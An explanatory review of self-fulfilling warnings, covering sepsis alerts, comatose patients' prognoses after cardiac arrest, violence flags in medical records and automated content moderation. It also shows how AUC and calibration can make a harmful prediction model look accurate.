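An alert can also make its own prediction look correct by changing how a patient is recorded. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a standard definition under which a patient has sepsis if staff order a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs are failing. If an alert prompts those orders for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient is recorded as having sepsis. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise when the four health systems in the study introduced Epic's new model, but this is weak evidence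 against the effect because they had already been using alerts from the old model.

Alerts can also seem predictive because they reflect what doctors already suspect. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so a doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score. In tests by outside researchers, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

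Epic replaced it in 2022 with a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the new version was just reflecting what clinicians already suspected. They counted only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model flagged a patient correctly, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders. Most of the model's accuracy therefore doesn't come from copying doctors' orders, although a nurse may have been worried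 well before anyone ordered a test.

An alert that follows a nurse's suspicion can still be useful, and CONCERN is designed to work this way. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, which comes from the university where Rossetti works, explains that nurses often notice subtle changes, such as a patient turning pale, but that their notes may not prompt immediate action. The icon passes the nurse's concern on to the rest of the team. An accuracy test that penalised CONCERN for following the nurses would overlook this purpose.

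### How often alerts have done harm

The six largest of these randomised trials cover about 156,000 patients and hospital stays. Three found fewer deaths, and three (the two kidney trials and the heart-ward display) found no overall effect. None found more deaths overall. The only sign of an alert increasing deaths comes from an unplanned subgroup of 765 patients at two hospitals. SCREEN also found measurable side effects, but alongside an estimated fall in deaths.

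Self-fulfilling harm therefore seems uncommon with this kind of alert, although an average over thousands of patients could hide harm to a few. This is probably largely because nurses and doctors normally give more care when they hear that a patient is getting worse, and more care usually makes death less likely. An alert that led staff to give up on a patient would make death more likely.

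## What follows when a patient is marked as dying or dangerous?

Some hospital warnings lead staff to do less for a patient or to approach them more warily. The most serious warnings concern people who stay in a coma after a cardiac arrest. These usually come from a doctor's prognosis based on tests, not from software. If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and family may agree to withdraw life support, such as the ventilator, and the patient then dies.

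Decisions to withdraw life support are common after cardiac arrest. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of resuscitated patients are comatose when they reach intensive care. Brain injury accounts for about two thirds of deaths among those who stay unconscious, and most of these deaths follow a decision to withdraw life support.

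### How a death seems to confirm the prognosis

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family decide to let him die. The decision may be entirely reasonable, but once Hans is dead, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

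Deaths after life support is withdrawn can also make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose a test gives 100 patients a poor prognosis, and 10 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw life support from 90 patients, including 9 of those 10. Only one patient recovers, so the test appears to be wrong in 1% of cases instead of 10%. Researchers who validate the test on these records will recommend it more strongly than they should. Leaving out the 90 patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors usually withdraw support from the patients who look worst, so the remaining patients aren't typical.

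Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, point out that each death after life support is withdrawn seems to prove the prognosis right, so experience can reinforce a doctor's pessimism without making it more accurate.

### How many of these patients might have recovered

Elmer and colleagues studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. About 26% regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 patients, or 60%, died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain. Most of these deaths followed the withdrawal of life support. The others followed organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors may have held back some treatments in those cases. If all 1,431 could have recovered, the recovery rate would have been 86%. Based on the records alone, the rate could therefore be anywhere from about 26%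 to 86%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

To narrow it, the researchers asked 38 international experts to review the cases in groups of three or four. The experts saw the original brain scans and independently estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All the experts gave this estimate |
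|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% of cases |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's main figure, 63.8%, is less alarming than it sounds, because it takes only one relatively optimistic expert per group, and a patient with a 1% chance of recovery will still almost certainly not recover. The median estimate was below 1%. On the other hand, the experts knew that these patients had died, and their own expertise came from similarly one-sided experience. They did recognise 30 patients who had recovered, but those patients' files ran until they left hospital, which made the task easier.

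Another method is to look at similar patients whose treatment continued. In *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) predicted that 19% of the patients whose doctors withdrew support early would otherwise have had a good outcome. According to NEJM Journal Watch, "early" meant within three days, and an earlier study had estimated 16%. Among all the patients without early withdrawal, 43% did well, but among those who most resembled the early-withdrawal group, only 21% did. About half of the apparent harm from early withdrawal was therefore due to existing differences between the patients.

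Even the adjusted estimates may be too high, because doctors at the bedside can see signs of brain damage that a registry doesn't record. The experts' estimates may be too low, for the reasons above, so the true figure probably lies in between. It must vary with how soon doctors decide and how many tests they use.

### Hospitals that rarely withdraw life support

Korean hospitals seldom withdraw life support, so doctors there have a better chance of discovering that a poor prognosis was wrong. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, used a registry of 1,373 Korean patients, of whom only 12 died or left the study after life support was withdrawn. They examined 660 patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, 108 of whom had recovered well six months later. The table shows how often six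 signs of severe brain injury had appeared in patients who then recovered. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Sign of severe brain injury | Recovered patients who had the test | Wrong predictions | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread swelling on a CT scan | 99 | 9 | 16.6% |
| High blood level of a protein from damaged nerve cells | 56 | 3 | 14.9% |
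| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 71 | 0 | 5.1% |
| Widespread damage on an MRI scan | 50 | 0 | 7.1% |
| Severely abnormal brain waves (EEG) | 43 | 0 | 8.2% |
| No brain response to stimulating a nerve in the arm | 18 | 0 | 18.5% |

No patient who recovered had two of these signs. Requiring two is safer because both tests would have to be wrong to produce a false prediction. If errors in the CT scan and the blood test were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.5% of patients who recover (9.1% × 5.4%). But errors aren't always independent. Sedatives, for example, can disturb both reflexes and brain waves.

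Finding no errors also doesn't prove the error rate is zero. If a test makes no errors among *n* recovered patients, the upper limit of the confidence interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For the blood test combined with the missing nerve response, Youn and colleagues give an upper limit of 30.8%, which corresponds to only ten recovered patients.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 German patients who had been comatose for at least three days and whose doctors continued life support for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome a year later. Within the first seven days, 15 patients had at least two bad test results, and one of them recovered. That patient had no bad results left by the second week. When the researchers used results from up to 14 days, 16 patients had at least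 two bad ones, and none recovered.

The researchers also looked at 39 patients they had excluded because doctors had withdrawn support earlier. These patients' test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did badly despite continued treatment. The nerve response was missing in 48% of them, compared with 7% of the other group. This suggests that doctors had mostly withdrawn support from people with little chance of recovery. There was at least one possible exception, a 36-year-old whose predicted risk of a poor outcome was only 20%, though serious illness outside the brain may explain that decision.

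Goetze and colleagues add that an Italian study in which doctors did not withdraw treatment also found no errors for any pair of recommended tests. Benghanem and colleagues conclude that self-fulfilling prognoses may not fully explain why the tests look accurate. Some bias could remain even in these countries, because doctors who expect a patient to die may treat them less intensively without formally withdrawing treatment.

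### Waiting and repeating the tests

Under Resuscitation Council UK's 2025 guidelines, doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts and rule out lingering effects of sedatives before judging the prognosis. A poor outcome is then likely if at least two of six kinds of sign are present. Doctors should discuss withdrawing life support separately from the prognosis, because that decision also depends on the patient's wishes, age and other illnesses.

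The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) recommends waiting at least 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. For cooled patients, this usually means at least five days after the heart restarts. It acknowledges that self-fulfilling prophecies affect many of the studies behind the tests. If the results conflict, doctors can keep observing the patient.

Some comatose patients wake late. *Distinct Trajectories of Consciousness Recovery During Targeted Temperature Management* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) covers 417 patients in Seoul. At 48 hours, 54 of them were responding no better than the patients who never woke, but 43 of the 54 recovered well, making up a third of all the good outcomes. On average they were responding much better by 72 hours, so the recommended wait would have protected many of them. It isn't long enough for everyone, since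 *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* reports that about one in ten patients still comatose at 72 hours eventually recovered. Slow-clearing sedatives were probably part of the reason for the delay.

Doctors don't always wait for a reliable prognosis before limiting treatment. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients die before anyone can make one. In a German study, *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

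The protocol for a trial of fever treatment, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, includes a further safeguard. An outside physician makes the prognosis without knowing which treatment the patient received, and gives no advice about withdrawing life support.

### The case for stopping treatment

Continuing treatment also has drawbacks. Six months after their cardiac arrests, 108 of the 660 Korean patients had recovered well, but 76 were in a coma or a vegetative state. Some people would rather die than live that way. *Categorisation of Survival and Death after Cardiac Arrest* reports that when families chose to continue treatment despite a poor prognosis, most of the patients who initially survived as a result had died or were doing badly a year later.

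*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also followed patients who had left one hospital in a coma or unresponsive after poor test results, and found no unexpected late recoveries. But *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* mentions other patients who recovered well after doctors had delayed withdrawing life-sustaining treatment only to arrange organ donation. These cases show that a confident prognosis can be wrong, but not that this happens often.

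Most poor prognoses seem to be right when they are based on several tests and several days of observation. The risk of a self-fulfilling warning is greater when doctors decide in the first days or rely on a single test. As Elmer and colleagues note, families can reasonably choose to withdraw life support while some hope of recovery remains, but to make that choice they need a realistic estimate of the chance of recovery.

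### Violence flags in medical records

A violence flag is a note in a patient's record that warns staff about past violent or threatening behaviour. Ambulance services can also attach flags to an address or phone number. The flag may help staff protect themselves, but it may also make them less tolerant or quicker to call security, and the patient may react badly.

Staff don't always see a flag in time for it to affect how they respond to the patient. Emergency nurses interviewed for *Barriers, enablers, and opportunities for organisational follow-up of workplace violence* said they rarely had this information before assessing a patient. In another set of interviews, *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags*, many nurses found flags a useful reminder to be careful or to use their safety training. The researchers thought flags were unlikely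 to prevent violence altogether, and warned of racial bias both in who gets a flag and in how staff react to it.

Behavioral flags are rare. Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*, found them in the records of 683 of 195,691 emergency patients. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 among Black patients and 2.4 among White patients.

This difference could come from how patients behaved or from whose behaviour staff chose to flag. Research on children suggests that staff's choices are at least part of the explanation. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* reports that staff in a children's emergency department flagged Black youths as aggressive more often than White youths, even when their recorded answers to screening questions were similar. The researchers couldn't check whether staff had other clinical reasons for the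 flags.

Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 55,865 patient encounters in *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* and also found more flags for Black children, particularly those under eight. Children that young are seldom a serious danger to staff, and Edwell and colleagues suggest staff may have been responding to their families.

The records also miss some violence. Nurses in the *Barriers* interviews described colleagues giving in to patients who shouted in the waiting room, with no investigation afterwards. A patient whom staff confronted might therefore have a flag when one who got their way by shouting does not.

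### Whether flags provoke violence or prevent it

*Hazard Flagging as a Risk Mitigation Strategy for Violence* covers 502 reports of violence against paramedics over 13 months. Supervisors read each report and added a flag if they expected the patient to be violent again, which they did in 99 cases. Flagging was associated with 6.21 times the odds of violence on later calls. For example, if violence occurred on 2% of comparable calls without a flag, it would occur on about 11% of calls with one.

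The researchers concluded that the process appears to identify potentially violent people reliably. It probably does, since supervisors chose which patients to flag based on their history. But the paramedics who met these patients again also expected trouble, which could have provoked some incidents or made paramedics more willing to report them. The odds ratio combines all three effects, and none of the flag studies described here separates the effect of the flag from that of the patient's history.

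It would be fairer to compare flagged and unflagged patients whose reports were equally serious. Supervisors probably differ in how readily they add flags, as the call-takers in Gillooly's study differed in how readily they gave calls a high priority. Researchers could use those differences to find out whether a flag itself makes later violence more or less likely.

The most impressive result in favour of flags comes from a US veterans' hospital. In 1989, David Drummond and colleagues reported on 48 patients at high risk of repeated violence. There were 91.6% fewer violent incidents in the year after the hospital introduced a programme for these patients than in the year before.

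The programme gave staff a planned response as well as a warning. In Relias Media's *‘Flagging’ disruptive patients reduces violence*, Drummond describes a patient who was getting more and more upset. Staff gave him a plan that let him call on Sundays and Thursdays. He liked it and called less often, but still felt connected to the hospital. Drummond also says that some patients enjoyed the attention that came with a flag, so being marked as dangerous doesn't always make people feel rejected.

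The programme may not have caused the whole fall. It had no comparison group, and the hospital had chosen these patients because of their recent violence. People chosen after an unusually bad year tend to have a better year next. If patients each average one incident a year, those who happened to have three in one year will average one in the next, a fall of two thirds without any programme. Patients who visit less often also have fewer opportunities to be violent at the hospital.

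Even if the programme caused most of the improvement, the plans may have mattered more than the flags. A hospital could test this by giving every such patient a plan and randomly choosing which also get a flag.

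## Does flagging users and posts lead to worse conduct online?

On a social media site, software can flag a comment, delete it and warn the author without involving anyone else. An online alert can therefore affect the flagged person directly as well as through a moderator, whereas a violence flag in a medical record has no effect until someone reads it.

### From a score to a sanction

A classifier gives each new post a score for how likely it is to break the rules. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook uses scores for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, the system hides a comment from anyone who hasn't changed the default settings. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author. If the author has recently broken the rules, it also blocks them from posting for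 a day.

Wikipedia leaves more of these decisions to volunteers. One of their tools, Huggle, sorts recent edits into a queue with the riskiest first. Another, RCFilters, marks risky edits with coloured dots. A volunteer who thinks an edit is damaging can revert it, restoring the earlier version of the page. Administrators can block a user who keeps causing trouble.

Flagging a post with a coloured dot or a place in the moderator's queue can change the moderator's decision, but the post's author usually won't know about the flag. Hiding a comment mainly changes what other people see and reply to. Authors learn from a deletion, warning or ban that they have broken a rule, and they may then comply, retaliate or leave. Developers may also use the moderator's decision as a label to train the next classifier to recognise bad posts. A flag could improve users' conduct and still distort the labels,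 so each effect needs its own evidence.

### Down-votes and deleted posts

The main evidence that negative reactions make people behave worse comes from the comment sections of news sites. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) trained a model to predict a post's share of up-votes from its wording alone, and used the prediction as a measure of quality. They then paired posts of almost identical predicted quality, one rated well by readers and the other badly. The two users in each pair had also written similar numbers of posts and received similar shares of up-votes in the past. CNN's site alone provided 35,640 pairs.

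The authors whom readers had voted down wrote worse in their next three posts, while the quality of the other authors' posts did not clearly change. Those with bad ratings also posted 30% more often than before, while those with good ratings posted 20% more often and those who got no feedback posted 15% less often. In the following week, the authors with bad ratings also voted other people down more often.

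The matching depends on a model that predicted votes poorly (the correlation was 0.22). The model only counts words and word pairs, so it can miss sarcasm or irrelevance that readers recognise. People whose posts were rated badly may therefore have been more hostile to begin with, and might have written worse posts next even without the downvotes.

*Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (2015), by the same three researchers, paired users whose first five posts had similar predicted quality but different treatment by moderators, who had deleted at least four of one user's posts and at most one of the other's. The users with more deletions wrote worse in their next five posts. The researchers treated these deletions as unfair, but a moderator who removes four posts out of five has often noticed something that the quality prediction didn't capture.

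### Users who leave

Some people respond to a sanction by leaving. The number of Wikipedia editors has been falling since 2007, and *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) lists aggressive quality control, which affects newcomers most, among the causes. According to *MoodBar* (2014), newcomers contributed in good faith at the same rate as earlier newcomers but faced a daunting number of rules and some unpleasant exchanges.

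*Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) cites research finding that people whose first edit created a new article were more than six times as likely to leave immediately if other editors deleted it. This comparison exaggerates the effect of deletion, because someone who came only to advertise a company probably never meant to stay. But in 45% of deletions for non-technical reasons, the article seemed to have been written in good faith about a subject that wasn't notable enough. Some of those writers might have become useful editors if someone had explained the notability rule.

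*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) reports that blocked users were much more likely to leave Wikipedia, especially in their first months. The chance of a previously blocked user being blocked again fell sharply over the user's first year, possibly because these users learned to behave or because the worst offenders left. The wording of a warning also matters. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* describes a 2012 experiment that randomly varied the messages newcomers received after their edits were reverted. The best message depended on why the newcomer had joined.

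Bans can also move bad conduct to another site. When Reddit sanctioned the communities r/The_Donald and r/Incels, both set up their own websites and encouraged their members to follow. Reddit's own records would show less rule-breaking after such a move even if the members behaved just as badly elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) therefore compared the communities' activity and content before and after they moved, and tracked individual users.

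### Automatic deletion on Facebook

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting people's comments improved their later conduct. They used 412 million Facebook comments by American adults from the summer of 2022, and compared people whose comments scored just above a deletion threshold with people whose comments scored just below it. Crossing the threshold only made deletion more likely, because other systems and user reports also affect what Facebook deletes. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour by the change in the chance of deletion, much as in the calculation for Gillooly's call-takers.

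First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion lowered this figure by about 0.12, or roughly half. It also reduced the number of comments they wrote by 4.6, from about 13, so part of the improvement came from people commenting less. Over four weeks, deletion no longer had a clear effect on how much they wrote, but they still broke the rules less. Results for repeat offenders were similar but less certain.

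Deletion also reduced violations by other people in shorter threads. In threads that had no more than 20 comments at the time, it prevented nearly one later violation per thread, compared with an average of about 1.5 just below the threshold. The reduction was almost as large when the researchers excluded the original author's comments. They found no clear effect in longer threads.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anyone's later conduct. Facebook hides comments that score just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion plus a warning with hiding, not with leaving the comment alone. The study also doesn't show the effect of deleting comments with much higher or lower scores.

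This is still better evidence than the studies of news sites, because two comments on either side of a threshold are almost equally bad, and we can't assume that about two posts that a moderator treated differently. But the findings may be compatible. Cheng, who worked on all three studies and had moved to Meta by 2022, tested quite different experiences. A single deletion with a warning may teach someone the rules, whereas a down-vote gives no reason, and losing four of your first five posts may feel like persecution. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) cites supporting research on Reddit, which found that users who had a post removed were less likely to lose another if they had received an explanation.

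### Asking people to reconsider

A platform can also warn people before they post. Katsaros and colleagues ran a six-week randomised trial on Twitter with 219,052 users who had written a reply that the company's software classified as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt that asked them to review the reply and let them send, edit or delete it. These users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies during the trial than the other group, an average of 5.80 compared with 6.20. The total number of replies did not differ significantly between the groups.

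After seeing the prompt, users sent 69% of replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. The researchers read 100 of the edited replies and judged that 37 had become less offensive and 3 more offensive. If that sample is typical, the prompt made about 8% of all prompted replies milder and fewer than 1% harsher. Users also became more likely to ignore the prompt each time they saw it.

Another 18 of the 100 edits only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. If the software misses disguised words, some of the recorded improvement isn't real. Facebook's figures have the same weakness, since they count only the violations that Facebook caught. However, people outside the trial, who had no prompt to evade, also behaved slightly better when they replied to users who had been shown prompts. Of those replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% of replies to the other group. The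 prompt therefore seems to have been a weak self-defeating warning. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

### How a coloured dot changes a moderator's decision

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied how flags affect moderators in 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A tool called RCFilters flags edits with colored dots, based on the probability that an edit is damaging, as estimated by a classifier called ORES. A yellow dot means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". The researchers compared edits that scored within 0.03 of each threshold and counted how many were reverted by someone else within 48 hours.

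Moderators can also see clues about who made an edit. People who edit without an account appear under their IP address, and many moderators distrust them. A registered editor without a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, is probably new. The table gives the estimated share of edits that moderators reverted on English Wikipedia.

| Dot and type of editor | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold |
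|---|---|---|
| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow, registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow, registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

A yellow dot roughly tripled the chance that moderators would revert a registered editor's work, though the edits on either side of the threshold were nearly the same. The red dot had a smaller effect, raising the overall revert rate from about 73% to about 80%. That result is less reliable because, in some languages, bots automatically revert edits at this threshold.

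The orange dots narrowed the gap between how often moderators reverted edits by unregistered and registered editors. Moderators reverted unregistered editors' edits 18 percentage points more often when the edits had no dot, and about 6 points more often when they had one. The dots seem to have drawn moderators' attention to bad edits by editors they would normally have trusted. But ORES is biased against unregistered editors, so an unregistered editor's edit may be less damaging than a registered editor's edit with the same score. If so, treating edits with equal scores equally would still be somewhat unfair to unregistered editors.

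The results for user pages are less encouraging. A yellow dot led to about 125 extra reverts per 1,000 edits by registered editors without a user page, compared with 34 for those with a user page. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that well-meaning newcomers make many of the edits that get yellow dots. Since newcomers often leave after a revert, the dots may have driven some of them away, but the researchers didn't track what the editors did next.

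To test whether the extra reverts were mistakes, the researchers measured how often a third editor undid a revert. For unregistered editors, this share fell slightly at the orange threshold, from 3.08% of reverts to 2.81%, and at the red one, from 3.33% to 2.92%. For editors without a user page, there was no detectable change. This suggests that the dots didn't make moderators more careless. But because there were more reverts overall, the number of disputed ones still rose at the orange threshold, from roughly 10 to 14 per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors. Third editors may also miss mistakes or trust the same dot.

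### What the next classifier learns

A new classifier trained on these reverts would rate edits just above the yellow threshold as about three times as likely to be damaging as edits just below it, although most of that difference would come from the dot's effect on reverts.

The developers of ORES partly avoided this problem. Volunteers labelled edits for training without seeing who had made them, so a revert didn't automatically count as proof of damage. But the developers also added established editors' edits to the training data, assuming they were harmless. This may have made the model too likely to rate experienced editors' work as harmless, and could be one reason for its bias against unregistered editors.

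Moderators' deletions can also reflect a user's reputation. In 2015, Cheng and colleagues compared early and late posts of similar predicted quality by users who were eventually banned. Moderators were more likely to delete the late posts. Posts by users who were never banned showed no such difference. A classifier trained on deletions might therefore learn to recognise unpopular people as well as bad posts.

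The same study trained a model to predict from a user's first ten posts whether moderators would ban them. It had an average AUC of 0.82, and the strongest single predictor was the share of posts that moderators had already deleted. If moderators used these predictions to decide whom to watch, they could delete more of those users' posts and so raise their later scores, much as extra patrols can raise crime forecasts. But the model was almost as accurate without deletion data (0.79), so such a loop would probably explain only a small part of its accuracy.

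### Forecasts that a conversation will turn hostile

Some software is designed to predict personal attacks before anyone has broken a rule. Telling participants that a discussion is tense might make them more careful, or it might prime them to read an ambiguous reply as an insult. *Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) tested a browser tool called ConvoWizard on ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. The tool warned users when a conversation seemed likely to turn uncivil and rescored their draft reply every five seconds.

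In the randomised part of the study, the researchers switched the tool on for about half of the discussions that 14 volunteers joined. They then compared 334 pairs of replies by the same person in conversations with similar risk scores. In tense conversations, volunteers with the tool spent 9% longer on their drafts, and questions made up 20.4% of their sentences, compared with 15.3% without it. Their drafts also became slightly less risky as they wrote, while drafts without the tool became slightly more risky.

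These are small effects in a group that had volunteered for a study of civility. The risk score is also a poor measure of success, because users could see it while they wrote. One said they kept rewording a reply until it "stopped showing up orange". Chang and colleagues didn't measure whether the other person's answer was friendlier, so we don't know whether the warnings prevented hostility. The model had also learned what counts as uncivil from comments the forum's moderators had removed, so it could repeat any bias in those decisions.

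In the first part of the study, 62% of the 47 survey respondents said false alarms were common. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, blame part of this problem on how forecasting systems trigger warnings. Existing systems use only the estimated chance of an attack and don't account for the possibility that the conversation will recover by itself. A method that accounts for recovery greatly reduced false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate.

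Moderators could use the same forecasts to step in early. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) calls this an important application and cites *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger and colleagues, 2022). Schluger and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators and let them try a tool that ranked live discussions by risk, but they didn't test how the discussions turned out. Wikipedia's rules don't let administrators punish anyone because of a forecast, so they can only join the conversation, calm people down or remind them of the rules.

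Several administrators said a polite comment often brought a discussion back on topic. Another had mostly stopped trying this, because people assume an administrator who turns up uninvited is preparing to punish them. This administrator sometimes sent a private message instead when they knew one of the people involved. If people become defensive when an administrator appears, stepping in because of an accurate forecast could help start the fight it predicted.

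## Why can a warning be accurate and harmful at once?

If the software forecast a fight and an administrator's arrival then started it, the records would show a correct forecast. Institutions usually judge a risk score by comparing it with such records, mostly using two measures, discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that don't. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases with a stated risk of 20% have the outcome.

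A score can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. Halving every stated risk would ruin a score's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. Giving every case the average risk would make a score perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5. Both measures compare the score with what happened after people responded to it, so neither can separate the effect of that response from the risk that existed anyway.

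### How harm can improve the ranking

In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise using it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit. Those patients die sooner than before, which makes the model better at separating the two groups than it used to be.

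Doctors use some scores to decide whom not to treat. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that their doctors expect to be futile.

An invented example shows how far the AUC can mislead. One group of 500 people has a 10% risk, another group of 500 has a 20% risk, and a model predicts both risks correctly. Responders act only on the second group. The table shows what happens if their response has no effect, does harm or helps.

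| Risk in the second group after the response | People who come to harm, both groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no effect) | 150 | 0.60 |
| 30% (harmful) | 200 | 0.66 |
| 12% (helpful) | 110 | 0.53 |

In the first row, 100 of the 150 people who come to harm (67%) are in the second group, as are 400 of the 850 who don't (47%). With only two scores, the AUC is a half plus half the difference between these shares, or 0.60. The harmful response raises the AUC because it widens the gap in harm rates between the groups, while the helpful response lowers it by nearly closing that gap. A hospital that kept the alert with the higher AUC would therefore keep the one that led to 50 more people being harmed and drop the one that spared 40.

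A rising AUC isn't always a bad sign, though. Van Amsterdam's group call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, which differs from the definition used here. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. A model can be self-fulfilling in their sense and still help. If doctors give an effective new treatment only to patients with a good prognosis, those patients do even better and the model's ranking of patients improves.

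Whether a change in AUC means harm therefore depends on who receives the treatment now and who received it before:

| Who receives the treatment now | Who received it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
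| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, the treatment changes for only one group, so any change in the AUC must come from that group. The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row, where patients with a poor prognosis have lost their treatment and the AUC can rise only if their outcomes have worsened. The two groups of 500 belong in the last row.

If a treatment helps everyone and doctors give it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC never falls, however well or badly the model ranked patients beforehand. In numerical experiments with ordinary-sized treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

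The table is of limited practical use because it assumes that the model has a single yes-or-no feature, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. Most hospitals already treat some high-risk patients before they install an alert, so the treatment of several groups can change at once. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking whether a model already deployed without a proper evaluation did harm. But one counterexample is enough to show that a high AUC doesn't make a model safe. American and European medicines regulators expect developers to monitor AI software after release, but the researchers point out that this mostly means monitoring predictive performance.

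### What calibration reveals

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, is more informative at first. The two-group model predicts a 20% risk for the second group. If 30% of that group come to harm, this suggests that the response to the warning did harm, whereas a rate of 12% suggests that it helped.

The same researchers proved a general version of this. A model that is calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every kind of patient it distinguishes, either the treatment doesn't change or the change doesn't affect the outcome. Under the theorem's assumptions, stable calibration therefore means that using the model didn't affect patients' outcomes, although developers normally take it as a sign of a good model.

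The theorem is about averages, however. Suppose the response raises the risk to 30% for half of the second group and lowers it to 10% for the other half. The group's overall risk is still 20% and the model remains perfectly calibrated, but 25 more people in one half come to harm and 25 fewer in the other. If the model has no data on what distinguishes the two halves, a calibration check can't detect the harm.

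Poor calibration doesn't prove that a response to a warning had an effect. An epidemic could raise the real risk from 20% to 30%, or closer recording could raise only the recorded risk by the same amount.

### How retraining hides the change

Developers often deal with poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data. If the response was harmful, the retrained model gives the second group a risk of 30%. It is well calibrated again, and its AUC is 0.66, up from 0.60. By both measures it looks at least as good as the original model, although 50 more people come to harm each time. The recent data no longer show that the second group's risk was once 20%.

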